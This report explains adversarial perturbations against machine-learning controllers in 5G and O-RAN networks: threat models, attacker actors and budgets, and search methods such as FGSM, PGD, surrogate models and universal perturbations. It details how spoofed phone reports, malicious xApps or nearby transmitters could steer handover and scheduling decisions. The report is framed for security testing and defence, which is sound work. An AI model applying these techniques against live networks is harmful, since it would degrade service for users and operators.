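# Adversarial perturbations against machine-learning controllers in cellular networks

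## How learned controllers run parts of a cellular network

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to the input of a trained model that makes the model's output worse. Researchers first documented the effect in image classifiers in the early 2010s, when changes too slight for a person to notice caused models to mislabel pictures. In a cellular network, the input is a set of radio measurements, and the output determines which phone the network serves next, how fast that phone sends data, which cell it joins, or where the antenna points. Engineers wrote fixed rules for these decisions for decades, but trained models have begun to replace some of those rules in commercial networks. Anyone who can alter the measurements may therefore be able to steer the decisions.

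In this report, a controller is the trained model together with the software that turns its output into a radio decision. It works in a control loop, repeatedly measuring, deciding and acting.

### Cells, resource blocks and beams

A mobile operator covers a territory with fixed radio sites. The equipment at a site is a base station, and the area that one of its antennas serves is a cell. A street-side mast often serves three cells, each covering a third of the circle around it. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026) divides the base station into a radio unit, which sends and receives signals, and a baseband unit, which does the digital processing. The base stations together form the radio access network (RAN), which links phones and other user equipment (UE) to the operator's core network and, through it, to the internet.

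The devices in a cell share its spectrum. 5G splits the spectrum into narrow subcarriers, and the base station allocates capacity in resource blocks of twelve neighbouring subcarriers. A common 5G channel, 100 MHz wide, contains 273 resource blocks. Modern base stations can also concentrate a signal's energy in one direction, forming a beam. An antenna panel with dozens of small elements does this by shifting the timing of the signal at each element so that the waves add up in that direction and largely cancel in others.

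### One minute on a bus

Suppose a passenger watches a video on a bus travelling at 36 km/h. Over one minute, or 600 metres, the network makes four kinds of decisions about the phone.

Scheduling is the most frequent of these decisions. A typical 5G base station works in slots of half a millisecond, up to 120,000 a minute, and in each slot the scheduler divides the resource blocks among the devices with data waiting. The standard rule, proportional fairness, gives each block to the device with the highest ratio r/R, where r is the data rate the device could achieve on that block now and R is its average rate over the recent past. If the passenger's phone could receive 40 Mbit/s and has averaged 10, its ratio is 4. If a phone beside the mast could receive 100 and has averaged 50, its ratio is 2, so the passenger's phone gets the block even though the other phone has the better link.

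Link adaptation then sets the modulation and coding, which determine how many bits each radio symbol carries and how many of those bits are used to correct errors. Sending less data than the channel can carry wastes capacity, but sending too much causes errors, and the base station has to send the data again. The phone reports its channel quality as a number from 0 to 15, and a table converts the number into a setting. Because the report is already some milliseconds old, the base station keeps correcting its estimate of the channel, raising it slightly after every block that arrives intact and lowering it by a larger step after every failure. If the upward step is one ninth the size of the downward step, nine successes cancel one failure, so the block error rate (the share of blocks that arrive with errors) settles near 10 percent, the usual target.

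Meanwhile the bus moves across the antenna's field of view. At a distance of 100 metres, its direction from the antenna changes by almost six degrees a second, so the phone can leave a narrow beam within a couple of seconds. To keep up, the base station sends a reference signal on each beam in turn, commonly every 20 milliseconds. The phone measures the reference signal received power (RSRP) of each beam and reports the strongest, and the base station switches to that beam.

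Towards the end of the minute the bus turns a corner, and the phone starts to receive the next cell more strongly than the current one. Once the difference has exceeded a set margin, such as 3 dB, for a set time, such as 160 milliseconds, the phone reports it and the base station orders a handover. The strongest-signal rule would simply connect each device to the cell it receives best. The added margin and delay keep a phone from switching back and forth between two cells of nearly equal strength.

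| Decision | Input | Output | Timescale | Rule without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Waiting data, channel quality, past rates | A device for each resource block | 0.5 to 1 ms | Proportional fairness |
| Link adaptation | Channel reports, record of failed blocks | Modulation and coding | Each transmission | Table with running correction |
| Beam selection | RSRP of each beam | Beam to use | Tens of ms | Try all beams, take the strongest |
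| Handover | RSRP of serving and neighbouring cells | Target cell and moment | Hundreds of ms to seconds | Neighbour stronger by a margin for a set time |

A learned controller usually replaces only the decision step in such a procedure. The phone still measures and reports, and the base station still issues its commands in the standard format. A link-adaptation model predicts the channel at the moment of sending instead of treating the last report as current. A beam model uses measurements of a few beams to infer which of the rest is strongest, which takes less time than a full sweep. A handover model can use information that the fixed rule leaves out, such as how crowded the target cell is or where the phone seems to be heading.

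### O-RAN and the path of a measurement

Operators traditionally bought the radio unit, the baseband unit and the link between them from one manufacturer, and nobody else could add control software. O-RAN, a 2018 architecture, splits the base station into separate units with open interfaces. It also adds a platform for control applications, the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC). The near-real-time RIC hosts xApps, whose control loops take between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. The non-real-time RIC hosts rApps, whose loops take longer than a second and often run over minutes or hours. Scheduling and link adaptation are too fast for either RIC, so they stay inside the base station. Handover and the steering of traffic between cells fit an xApp well.

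The bus passenger's phone averages a few raw RSRP measurements, rounds the result and sends it to the base station. The base station passes it to the near-real-time RIC over the E2 interface, either unchanged or as part of an average for the cell. The RIC stores it in a database with telemetry from the rest of the area (the measurements that devices and cells report). The xApp reads the values it needs, rescales them and feeds them to its model. If the model outputs "move this phone to cell B", the instruction goes back over E2 and the base station sends the phone an ordinary handover command. An rApp receives its data over the O1 interface, which collects performance records for the operator's management system. It can influence the faster loop by sending policies to the near-real-time RIC over the A1 interface.

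Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, point out two problems with this arrangement. Telemetry arrives late and in aggregated form, so a controller acts on coarse, slightly outdated information. Several applications from different developers may also act on the same radio resources, with conflicting results. The length of the data path also matters for security, because a reading passes through a phone, the air, a base station, an interface and a database before any model uses it, and someone could alter it at each of these points.

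### Reinforcement learning

Many of these controllers use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At each step the controller receives a state, such as the RSRP values and loads of the nearby cells, and picks an action, such as a handover. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The designer might use total throughput minus a penalty for dropped connections. The controller's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network for the policy or for estimating future reward. Kirana and colleagues call reinforcement learning the preferred method in O-RAN. Lu and colleagues say it is appealing because nobody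 has to label the right action for every network condition or write down a complete model of traffic and radio propagation, and because it can credit an action whose benefit comes later. Decisions also affect later states. If a bad handover crowds the target cell, the controller has to make its next decision with that cell crowded.

### What counts as an adversarial perturbation

Let x be the list of numbers a model reads at one moment. The attacker replaces it with

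x' = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

and chooses the change δ so that the resulting decision is worse for users. The bound ε is the attacker's budget. The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of size, and the choice of norm decides what "small" means. Under the maximum norm no single measurement may move by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker may spend the whole budget on one measurement or spread it over many.

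Attackers can also manipulate fixed rules. Under the handover rule with a 3 dB margin, a phone that receives its own cell at −98 dBm and a neighbour at −96 dBm stays on its own cell, because the gap is only 2 dB. An attacker who can change each measurement by up to ε = 1 dB can lower the first value and raise the second, which widens the gap to 4 dB and triggers a handover if the change lasts long enough. This can happen only if the gap lies within 2ε of the margin, which an engineer can calculate exactly. A neural network with hundreds of inputs has no such explicit threshold, so a tester has to search for the worst change.

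The number of inputs also explains why an adversarial perturbation can shift a model's output more than random measurement noise of the same size. A model might add up 100 measurements, each multiplied by 0.1 or −0.1, and act on the total. If noise randomly moves each measurement up or down by 1 dB, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 1. An attacker who raises the measurements with positive weights by 1 dB and lowers the others by 1 dB shifts the total by 10. For small changes, a neural network behaves roughly like this sum, so good performance on noisy data is weak evidence that it can withstand deliberately chosen changes.

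A brute-force jammer transmits enough power to drown out the wanted signal, so phones lose data whatever policy the network follows, and replacing the model with a fixed rule would not help. An adversarial perturbation instead leaves the radio link usable and causes harm by leading the controller to make a poor choice. The two can overlap in practice, since a weak transmission that only shifts a measurement is one way to deliver a perturbation.

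Poisoning changes a model by altering its training data. An adversarial perturbation alters the input to a model already in use and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. If a controller keeps learning during operation, a perturbation can also poison it, because the altered input may later be used for training.

### What operators run in 2026

Link adaptation is the clearest case of a learned controller in everyday use. BT announced on 26 November 2026 that Ericsson's version was running across its EE network in London. The model uses channel information and other data from the device to predict a transmission rate. BT said the model raised average download throughput by 26 percent and spectral efficiency (data carried per unit of spectrum) by more than 13 percent over conventional link adaptation, according to Voice&Data's *BT and Ericsson deploy AI scheduler across EE's London network*.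 TelecomTalk's *How a Software Update Made EE's London 5G Downloads 26% Faster* noted that BT gave no breakdown by neighbourhood. The average could have risen even if the worst-served users gained nothing.

SoftBank uses a machine-learning controller to adjust antenna coverage at large arenas in the Tokyo area, where crowds arrive and leave within minutes. Bowling (2026) reported in *AI-Enhanced MIMO Implementation* that the system takes in user distribution and beam-direction estimates once a minute. In the trial before this deployment, at Expo 2025 in Osaka, downlink throughput during rapid traffic swings rose from 76.9 to 95.5 Mbit/s, according to *SoftBank, Ericsson use AI to optimize massive MIMO coverage* in RCR Wireless News.

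In the United States, Tomás (2026), in *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test*, reported in October that AT&T and Verizon had measured gains in throughput, spectral efficiency and coverage from AI features. In November, Verizon and Ericsson reported that rApps in the field had raised downlink throughput by up to 8.9 percent and uplink throughput by up to 8 percent. One of these rApps reshapes antenna coverage around the clock without human intervention. The national rollout of the platform that hosts the rApps had barely started. Telecompaper's *Verizon commences roll-out of AI RAN optimisations through Ericsson Intelligent Controller* gave the end of 2026 as the deadline for the first installations. AT&T's evidence for learned link adaptation is at an earlier stage. In March, AT&T (2026) described an end-to-end proof of concept on the cloud hardware it plans to use.

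Trials on live traffic are more numerous than finished deployments:

- T-Mobile tried the same link-adaptation software at large scale in the United States. Ericsson (2026) reported close to 10 percent better spectral efficiency and up to 15 percent more downlink throughput than with rule-based methods.
- SoftBank (2026) tested it on its commercial 5G network in Japan and included robustness and stability among the criteria.
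- T-Mobile also tried learned beamforming in New York and measured 16 percent more downlink throughput per user at peak hours, though it did not disclose the number of sites, according to TechRadar's *'This is a wow moment'*.
- KDDI, a Japanese operator, ran an rApp trial over about 1,500 5G cells and 1,300 4G cells early in the year. Average uplink throughput rose by 9.6 percent in 4G but only 3.1 percent in 5G, Converge Digest's *Ericsson and KDDI complete AI driven uplink optimization trial* reported.

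Handover, the switch of a device from one cell to another, lags behind other network functions in adopting learned control. In July, Ericsson, AT&T and the chip maker MediaTek completed a field trial that cut the interruption during handover by up to 25 percent, but the feature they tested is a faster signalling procedure, which Ericsson presents as groundwork for later AI-based mobility (Ericsson, 2026). Verizon has built its own application to hand home-broadband devices over from 4G to 5G, but does not say that it uses a trained model.

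Some "AI-RAN" announcements describe work other than learned control. T-Mobile, Nokia and Nvidia routed a call through radio software running on graphics processors, which demonstrates the hardware but provides no evidence of a learned decision. Deutsche Telekom (2026) measured 10 to 15 percent more uplink throughput in the laboratory with a model that estimates the radio channel, but the field trial has not yet taken place. The model makes no control decisions itself, although later decisions may depend on its estimate.

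The commercial systems above run either inside the base station or in slower loops of a minute or more, and none of them is an xApp. According to ETN's *Ericsson vie tekoälyn tukiasemaan*, Ericsson designs its base-station models to respond in as little as microseconds. Researchers develop reinforcement-learning xApps on emulators and testbeds such as Colosseum and OpenRAN Gym, and Lu and colleagues list the gap between simulation and real networks as an obstacle to deployment. A vulnerability found in a research xApp therefore does not necessarily apply to a vendor's link-adaptation model, which has different inputs and runs in a different part of the network.

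3GPP, the body that writes the specifications for 4G and 5G, standardises the signalling around the models and leaves their design to manufacturers. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025) traces how Releases 16 to 20 of the specifications turn AI from an experimental feature into a managed function, and names model drift and limited transparency among the problems that remain without a common framework for managing models. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, part of Release 19, lists three uses for the radio link: beam management, positioning and the prediction of channel state information (CSI), the detailed description of the channel that a device feeds back to the base station. The list includes neither handover nor compression of that feedback, although a separate part of the standard has, since Release 18, let neighbouring base stations exchange predictions for load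 balancing, energy saving and mobility. Release 20 was still in progress in April 2026, when 3GPP (2026) reported that its architecture and security groups were a little over a third of the way through their specification work.

In Release 19, 3GPP allows CSI prediction only over time and places the model on the user's device. The base station receives the device's forecast, but the operator cannot directly see the measurements used to compute it.

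## Finding out who can change the inputs and by how much

An operator cannot fully check channel forecasts from phones, or many other inputs that come from equipment it does not own or pass through software from several companies. A threat model lists a controller's inputs, who could alter each one, how much effort or money that would take, and the limits on the alteration. A tester writes the threat model before searching for harmful perturbations, because it determines which entries of the change δ may differ from zero and how large they may be.

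### Following each input back to its source

*Enhancing O-RAN Security* (Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues, 2024) traced the inputs of an xApp that assigns devices to cells. The phones' RSRP reports reach the xApp through the serving cell and the RIC, as in the bus example. The xApp uses each RSRP to estimate how much data the link could carry, divides that estimate by the number of devices sharing the cell, and feeds sums of the results to a neural network. An attacker could interfere with the radio measurement, the links that carry the telemetry, or the model's inputs directly.

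The same method works for any controller. The tester starts from the values that the model reads and works back to the physical event behind each one. For a simple handover xApp, the result might look like this:

| Input | Where it starts | Who could alter it | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSRP of serving and neighbouring cells | Measurement on the phone | A nearby transmitter, the phone, the serving cell, an intermediary on E2, another application | Power and position for the transmitter, the reporting range for the others |
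| Load of each cell | Count in the base station | The cell, an intermediary on E2, another application | 0 to 100 percent |
| Load threshold for moving devices | Policy sent over A1 | An rApp, an intermediary on A1 | Range of the policy format |

The second row leaves out phones because they do not report the cell's load. A phone can still raise the load by sending real traffic, but that uses up data and shows in the operator's counters.

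The number of inputs an actor can change matters as much as the size of each change. Balakrishnan and colleagues simulated a network with 50 devices and 6 cells, which gives up to 300 RSRP values. One phone that sends false reports can change at most six of them. A transmitter affects the values reported by nearby phones, and an application that can write to the RIC's database might change all 300. A tester can represent these differences by setting a separate limit for each input, |δᵢ| ≤ εᵢ, with εᵢ set to zero for inputs the actor can't change.

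### Five kinds of actor

Anyone can buy a phone, so a dishonest device is the easiest foothold for an attacker to get. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) rates it "easy" for such a device to manipulate its own data, and much harder to manipulate data from a cell, since the attacker would have to break into the cell first. The "easy" rating may understate the difficulty, because ordinary apps cannot change measurement reports and the attacker needs control of the modem software. An attacker with that control has a large perturbation budget. The 5G format for RSRP reports runs from −156 to −31 dBm in 1 dB steps, and the phone can send any value in that range unless the network checks whether it is plausible.

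A compromised cell can alter more inputs, because it can change its own load figures as well as the reports of every device it serves. The attacker needs access to the base station's software or hardware, for example through an insider or a supplier. An attacker without that access can set up an unauthorised cell, which broadcasts its own reference signals and can cause uncompromised phones to report misleading measurements.

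A malicious application works inside the RIC, where xApps share a telemetry database called the Shared Data Layer. The threat model in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) is an xApp with permission to write to this database that replaces some of the values before another xApp reads them. An rApp that cleans and combines measurements for other applications could alter its output in the same way. The xApp has less time to make the change, while a value altered in an rApp's slower loop may stay in use for minutes or hours.

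An application with permission to send control commands has little need to perturb inputs, since it could order a bad handover directly. Perturbations matter mainly when an application is allowed to write data but not issue commands, or when its developer wants the bad decisions to look like another vendor's fault.

An intermediary sits on an interface between two components and changes messages in transit. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (Villa, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstrated attack of this kind on A1, which works if the operator does not strictly enforce TLS, the usual protocol for encrypted connections. It also cites a testing tool that found TLS missing from many policy servers, including some from open-source O-RAN projects. Findings about open-source servers may not apply to commercial products. Operators can encrypt E2 traffic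 with IPsec, but this adds 57 bytes to each packet and some delay, which is undesirable in a fast control loop.

The last actor is an attacker who uses a transmitter to distort measurements over the air. This attacker needs no account, certificate or other access to the network, but the transmitter must be near the target phones. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider it increasingly difficult to reach every phone in a network this way, and think an attacker would very likely affect only some, typically in one area. They therefore also tested attacks on a subset of devices.

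The number of papers about an actor is a poor guide to how likely an attack by that actor is. Villa and colleagues compared the threats listed in O-RAN's own specification with published experiments in a collection of 35 papers. They found 77 threats and 25 studies for the near-real-time RIC, 47 threats and one study for the distributed unit (the part of the base station that does the scheduling), and 26 threats and no studies for user devices. They explain that free RIC software and documented testbeds make RIC experiments easy, and that researchers often treat phone security as a separate subject. They advise academics to shift their work from further adversarial examples to the neglected components.

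### What O-RAN requires, and why it may not be enough

Gajjar and colleagues summarise the safeguards in O-RAN's security requirements. An xApp must present a certificate signed by the operator, and the RIC must authenticate the xApp before giving it access to the shared database. The two then communicate over a TLS connection in which each side verifies the other. During installation, the platform checks a cryptographic signature to make sure nobody has modified the software package. Role-based access control limits each application to the data its role needs, and finer rules can depend on the application's function or the operating context. Similar requirements apply to rApps.

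These measures would stop an unknown program from connecting to the RIC and writing to its database, but they do much less against a program the operator has installed. A signature shows who supplied a package and that it has not changed since, but the supplier may have unknowingly included a compromised library, or included code that stays inactive until after installation. Gajjar and colleagues point out that most RICs do not monitor how an application behaves once it is running. They compare this to phone app stores, where malicious apps still get past vetting.

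Access rules can also be too broad. If an operator gives write access to an application that only needs to read telemetry, the application can be used to insert false values. An audit of community-developed RIC software found passwords written into the code and insecure default settings. Gajjar and colleagues also cite less relevant incidents, including a breach at NTT Com that exposed information from nearly 18,000 organisations and a leak of 26.96 million user records at SK Telecom. Both show that telecom operators make serious security mistakes, but neither involved a RIC or altered controller inputs.

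It is therefore useful for a threat model to identify which applications currently have write access to each input. The operator can determine this from its access rules, without guessing how trustworthy each vendor is.

### Why encryption does not protect the measurement

Encryption and signatures protect a message only from the moment the sender creates it. Suppose a phone would normally receive a neighbouring cell at −95 dBm, and a nearby transmitter shifts the reading to −89. The phone reports −89 and encrypts the report correctly. Every later check passes, because −89 is what the phone measured. An attacker who controls a phone can get the same result by making up the number, since the phone holds valid keys.

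Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend encrypting telemetry and running the xApp in a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor that other software cannot read. They expect these measures to be effective against direct changes to the model's inputs and to hide its parameters from an attacker. They say the measures cannot stop interference during the RSRP measurement, so they also train the model to be more robust.

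### Four units for the budget

Papers state the attacker's budget in different units, so the same number can mean a negligible change in one paper and a drastic change in another.

The most common unit is ε on normalised features, which the designer has rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An ε of 0.05 lets the attacker change an input by up to 5 percent of its range, so the physical size of the change depends on the range the designer chose. For RSRP, the limit is 5 dB if the range is −140 to −40 dBm, and 2.5 dB if it is −110 to −60 dBm. For cell load, the same ε allows a change of five percentage points.

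The unit also doesn't show whether anyone could produce the change. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' xApp, the estimate for one link counts toward both a total for the phone and a total for the cell, so a real change in RSRP changes both totals. An attacker who edits the features directly can change only one, which may create a combination that no set of measurements would produce.

For attacks over the air, Balakrishnan and colleagues use the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), the power of the perturbation divided by the noise power in the receiver, expressed in decibels. They treat a PNR of 9 dB as raising the noise floor by 9 dB. The xApp estimates link capacity with the Shannon formula, which gives the highest rate a noisy channel can carry for each hertz of bandwidth:

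c = log₂(1 + S/N)

Here S is the signal power and N the noise power. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, and c = log₂(101) = 6.66 bit/s/Hz. Raising the noise floor by 9 dB multiplies N by 7.94. The ratio falls to 12.6, or 11 dB, and c = log₂(13.6) = 3.76 bit/s/Hz. The controller now believes that the link can carry 43 percent less than before. (Strictly, a perturbation 9 dB above the noise adds to the noise already present, so the floor rises by 9.5 dB.)

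A perturbation 9 dB above the noise has almost eight times the noise power. Balakrishnan and colleagues still call this a low budget, because received power is typically a few tens of decibels above the noise. PNR leaves out the strength of the wanted signal, however. The same 9 dB rise lowers the estimate by 22 percent for a link at 40 dB, but by about three quarters for a link at 5 dB, which a phone at the edge of a cell might have.

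The perturbation-to-signal ratio compares the perturbation with the wanted signal instead of the noise. In decibels it equals the PNR minus the signal-to-noise ratio, so in the 20 dB example it is 9 − 20 = −11 dB. The same perturbation is eight times as strong as the noise and 8 percent as strong as the signal, so an author can make it look large or small by choosing which ratio to report. A fixed perturbation-to-signal ratio also implies that the attacker's power at the phone rises and falls with the signal, which would be hard to achieve with a real transmitter as the phone moves.

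The effect of a perturbation also depends on whether the attacker can shift each input in a different direction. Suppose a phone receives two cells equally well, both at 20 dB. A uniform 9 dB rise in noise lowers both estimates to 3.76, so the cells remain tied. If the attacker can instead shift each RSRP value by 9 dB up or down, the estimates can become 9.64 and 3.76, which makes one cell look clearly better to the controller. A test that allows this is much harsher than one that only adds 9 dB of noise, so calling it "9 dB of noise" is misleading.

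Average perturbation distance, which Gajjar and colleagues report, measures the change actually made rather than the change allowed. For N altered inputs it is

APD = (1/N) Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖₂

that is, the mean Euclidean length of the change. An average can hide a few very large changes among many small ones, and the length grows with the number of values in each input. If every one of n values moves by ε, the length is ε√n. For a 128 × 128 image and an ε of 0.05, that makes 6.4. Yet the paper reports about 0.05 for its image-based test at that setting, which suggests that the calculation included a scaling step missing from the formula. For a power-saving rApp with far fewer inputs, the paper gives 0.22 at the same ε. The two figures are probably on different scales, and a tester should not compare them.

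A threat model is easier to check if it states the budget in each input's original unit, such as decibels for RSRP and percentage points for load, and converts it to ε only for the calculation.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker's capability depends on knowledge as well as access to inputs, and Habler and colleagues grade knowledge separately. The most knowledgeable attacker knows the exact model and its training data. The next knows the algorithm and its settings, the next only the algorithm, and the last only the task. They also distinguish an attacker who sees the model's confidence in each option from one who sees only the final decision.

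White-box knowledge is realistic for someone at the company that built or hosts the model, or for anyone if the operator uses a published model. It is a strong assumption for a phone user attacking a vendor's proprietary software. Testers still use it because model details can leak and because it gives the most severe result for a given perturbation budget. The advantage of full knowledge can be small. In the simulation by Balakrishnan and colleagues, a 9 dB attack lowered the coverage rate by about 13 percent with full knowledge of the model, and by about 10 percent with a surrogate model that had the right architecture but random weights. At larger budgets, the surrogate attack was noticeably less effective than the full-knowledge attack.

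Gajjar and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the model's inputs and final decisions but not its internals. This assumption fits an application that can read the shared database and observe the resulting commands. An outside company that subscribes to network analytics over the Y1 interface may also see enough to build a surrogate model, even though it cannot write to any input. A single phone has access only to its own reports and handovers, not to the load of the cells or other phones' reports.

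Habler and colleagues attacked a model that classifies a phone's signal as excellent, good, average or poor. Their method assumes the phone can see only the model's decisions but can query it repeatedly. They found inputs that were excellent by expert rules but that the model classified as poor. A phone with such readings could keep good service while causing needless alarms and handovers. They ran the test on a fixed, simulated dataset. In a live network, cell load and radio conditions change between attempts, so the phone could not repeat a query under the same conditions, and an operator might notice the stream of odd reports.

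### Ranking the threats

A complete threat model can contain dozens of combinations of actor, input and method. Habler and colleagues developed a questionnaire and a scoring tool to put them in order. They cover six types of actor: the developers of applications, the developers of the RIC platform, the providers of container software, the providers of hardware, user devices, and third parties that supply data or models. For each attack the tool calculates

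risk = effectiveness × impact × likelihood

where effectiveness reflects earlier research, impact runs up to 10, and likelihood is the average score of the capabilities that the attack requires. Their worked example is a malicious device attacking a traffic-steering application. A white-box attack that misleads the model on any input scores 1 × 10 × 0.729 = 7.29. An attack based only on the model's decisions scores 0.5 × 10 × 0.729 = 3.64.

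The two attacks have the same likelihood, although one requires the complete model and the other requires only watching which cell serves the phone. They match because the questionnaire treats the model as available to the attacker, given that O-RAN's reference software is open. For a proprietary model, that answer would be wrong and the ranking would change. Averaging can also hide a nearly impossible requirement behind three easy ones. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.1 still average 0.78.

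*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) replaces the average with a product (0.1 in this example) and rescales it. It multiplies the rescaled product by success rates from published attacks on similar systems and by the severity of the impact. An attack scores zero if the actor lacks something essential to it. For instance, a white-box attack scores zero unless the actor has complete knowledge of the model or full access to its workings.

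They also applied the method to O-RAN traffic steering, with one malicious phone or a group of them as the attacker. Two forms of poisoning score highest, at 7.0 and 6.4, because the phones' data may later be used to retrain the model. Attacks on the model in use come next, at 5.5 for the decision-based version and 5.4 for the surrogate-based version. No white-box attack ranks in the top five. An operator that retrains on live telemetry should therefore include the training data in its threat model, even if its main concern is perturbations.

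These scores are more precise than the evidence for them justifies. Computer vision accounts for 56 percent of the publications in FRAME's dataset, and the method uses less similar cases when it finds no close match. A language model extracted the records, and a manual check of 50 found an average accuracy of 0.8. Three experts rated the O-RAN ranking 10 out of 10, but they were shown the ranking and did not produce their own for comparison. They also suggested adding a question about the number of queries, since monitoring could expose an attack that needs many. The scores can help a tester decide what to try first, but measuring the success rate for a particular controller requires attacking that controller.

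## Building a worst-case test

The threat model defines which inputs an attacker can change and by how much. The tester searches within those limits for the most damaging change, using a copy of the controller in a simulator or closed laboratory. Testing every combination is impossible, because ten possible values for each of 300 RSRP readings would give 10³⁰⁰ combinations. Most search methods therefore follow the gradient, which lists how quickly the model's output changes as each input changes.

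### A decision with four inputs

Suppose a controller reads four normalised inputs and scores cell A 0.05 higher than cell B. This margin depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights 2, −1, 0.5 and −1.5. Raising the first input by 0.01 therefore raises the margin by 0.02, while raising the second by the same amount lowers it by 0.01.

The tester may change each input by up to ε and wants cell B to win. The best strategy is to lower the inputs with positive weights and raise those with negative weights, each by the full ε. The margin then falls by

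(2 + 1 + 0.5 + 1.5)ε = 5ε

so any ε above 0.01 flips the choice. At ε = 0.012, the margin falls by 0.06 and ends at −0.01.

If the tester instead moves each input up or down at random, there are 16 possible combinations. The typical (root-mean-square) shift in the margin is √(2² + 1² + 0.5² + 1.5²)ε, or about 2.7ε. More than half of the combinations raise the margin or leave it unchanged. Only one of the 16 flips the choice at ε = 0.012, and only three do at ε = 0.02, which is twice the size needed for a deliberate change to flip it. A tester who tried a few random changes would probably conclude that the controller was safe.

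The gap between the worst change and one with random signs widens with the number of inputs, as in the earlier example with 100 measurements. For n weights of equal size, the worst change is √n times as effective, which is 2 times for four inputs and about 17 times for 300.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why image classifiers fail. They tested a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6 percent. Deliberate changes of up to a quarter of the pixel range raised the error rate to 99 percent. Neural networks they trained on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86 to 90 percent of the deliberately altered images, about as many as a network trained without noise.

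### Following the gradient

In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the values of the others, so there is no fixed list of weights to read off. The gradient at the current input takes their place. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

θ is the model's parameters, y is the correct answer, and J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry for each input. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry and moves every input by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. It needs one gradient computation, and for a linear model it finds the exact worst change under the maximum norm. In the four-input example, it changes the inputs by −ε, +ε, −ε and +ε.

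A neural network's gradient can change along the way, so a direction that does harm at the starting point may do little a short distance further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats FGSM as the one-step case of this procedure. Both methods are still in common use. Balakrishnan and colleagues attacked their cell-assignment xApp with PGD, and Gajjar and colleagues used both methods in 2025.

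The projection also enforces the threat model. If each input has its own limit εᵢ, the projection clips each one separately and keeps any input the attacker cannot reach fixed. In the four-input example, an attacker who controls only the first and fourth inputs shifts the margin by 3.5ε and needs an ε above 0.014, while one who controls only the third needs an ε above 0.1.

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) cites a theorem that, in the general case, the smallest successful perturbation under the Euclidean norm grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of total inputs to inputs the attacker can change. A phone that controls 6 of 300 RSRP values would therefore need a perturbation about 7 times as large as an attacker who controls all 300. This is a rough guide, because a phone's own six readings probably matter more to the decision about that phone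 than any other six.

### Searching without the model's internals

A tester at the company that built the controller can compute its gradients directly. A tester who has only a vendor's closed product, or who wants to know what an outsider could achieve, can train a surrogate model to imitate the controller. Gajjar and colleagues recorded 3,000 inputs to an interference-detecting xApp and the resulting decisions, then trained several neural networks to reproduce those decisions. They selected the network that agreed with the xApp most often on held-out data, computed perturbations on it, and applied them to the xApp.

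This works because models trained for the same task often share weaknesses. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that attacks designed for one reinforcement-learning algorithm also work well against others. However, a more faithful surrogate does not always produce a more damaging perturbation. In tests by Gajjar and colleagues, a single-layer surrogate matched only 62 percent of the xApp's decisions, yet at ε = 0.5 its universal perturbation did more damage than that of a surrogate that matched 99 percent. Attacking through several surrogates is therefore worthwhile.

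An attacker may not need recordings of the target controller. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker trains a surrogate on recordings of the same task done safely, possibly by a different controller, and sends no extra queries to the target. If the method also works on cellular networks, logs from another operator's network might be enough to train the surrogate.

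*FGGM* (2025) covers an attacker with partial knowledge, who knows a learned scheduler's policy but only the ranges of possible values for other users' channel reports. A phone user attacking an operator that runs a published model would be in this position.

A tester can also estimate the gradient by querying the controller. In the four-input example, raising the first input by 0.001 raises the margin by 0.002, which reveals the weight of 2. The general formula is

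∂J/∂xᵢ ≈ [J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where h is a small number and eᵢ is a change to input i alone. Each input needs two queries, so one gradient for 300 RSRP values takes 600 queries and a ten-step search takes 6,000. If the controller makes a decision every 100 milliseconds, the search lasts ten minutes, which is practical only in a simulator that holds the radio conditions still.

The search is harder if the tester sees only the final decision, because most small changes to the input don't affect that decision. One solution is to start from a very different input that already produces another decision and move gradually back towards the original input.

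### Universal perturbations and the time limit

A universal perturbation u is computed in advance and added to whatever input arrives. It has to satisfy two conditions:

‖u‖ ≤ ε and Pr[C(x + u) ≠ C(x)] ≥ 1 − ζ

C(x) is the model's decision and ζ is the share of inputs on which u may fail. To build u, the tester goes through a set of recorded inputs. For each input whose decision u doesn't already change, the tester finds the smallest extra change that flips the decision, adds it to u, and scales or clips the result to stay within the budget. The tester repeats this process until u fails on at most a share ζ of the recordings.

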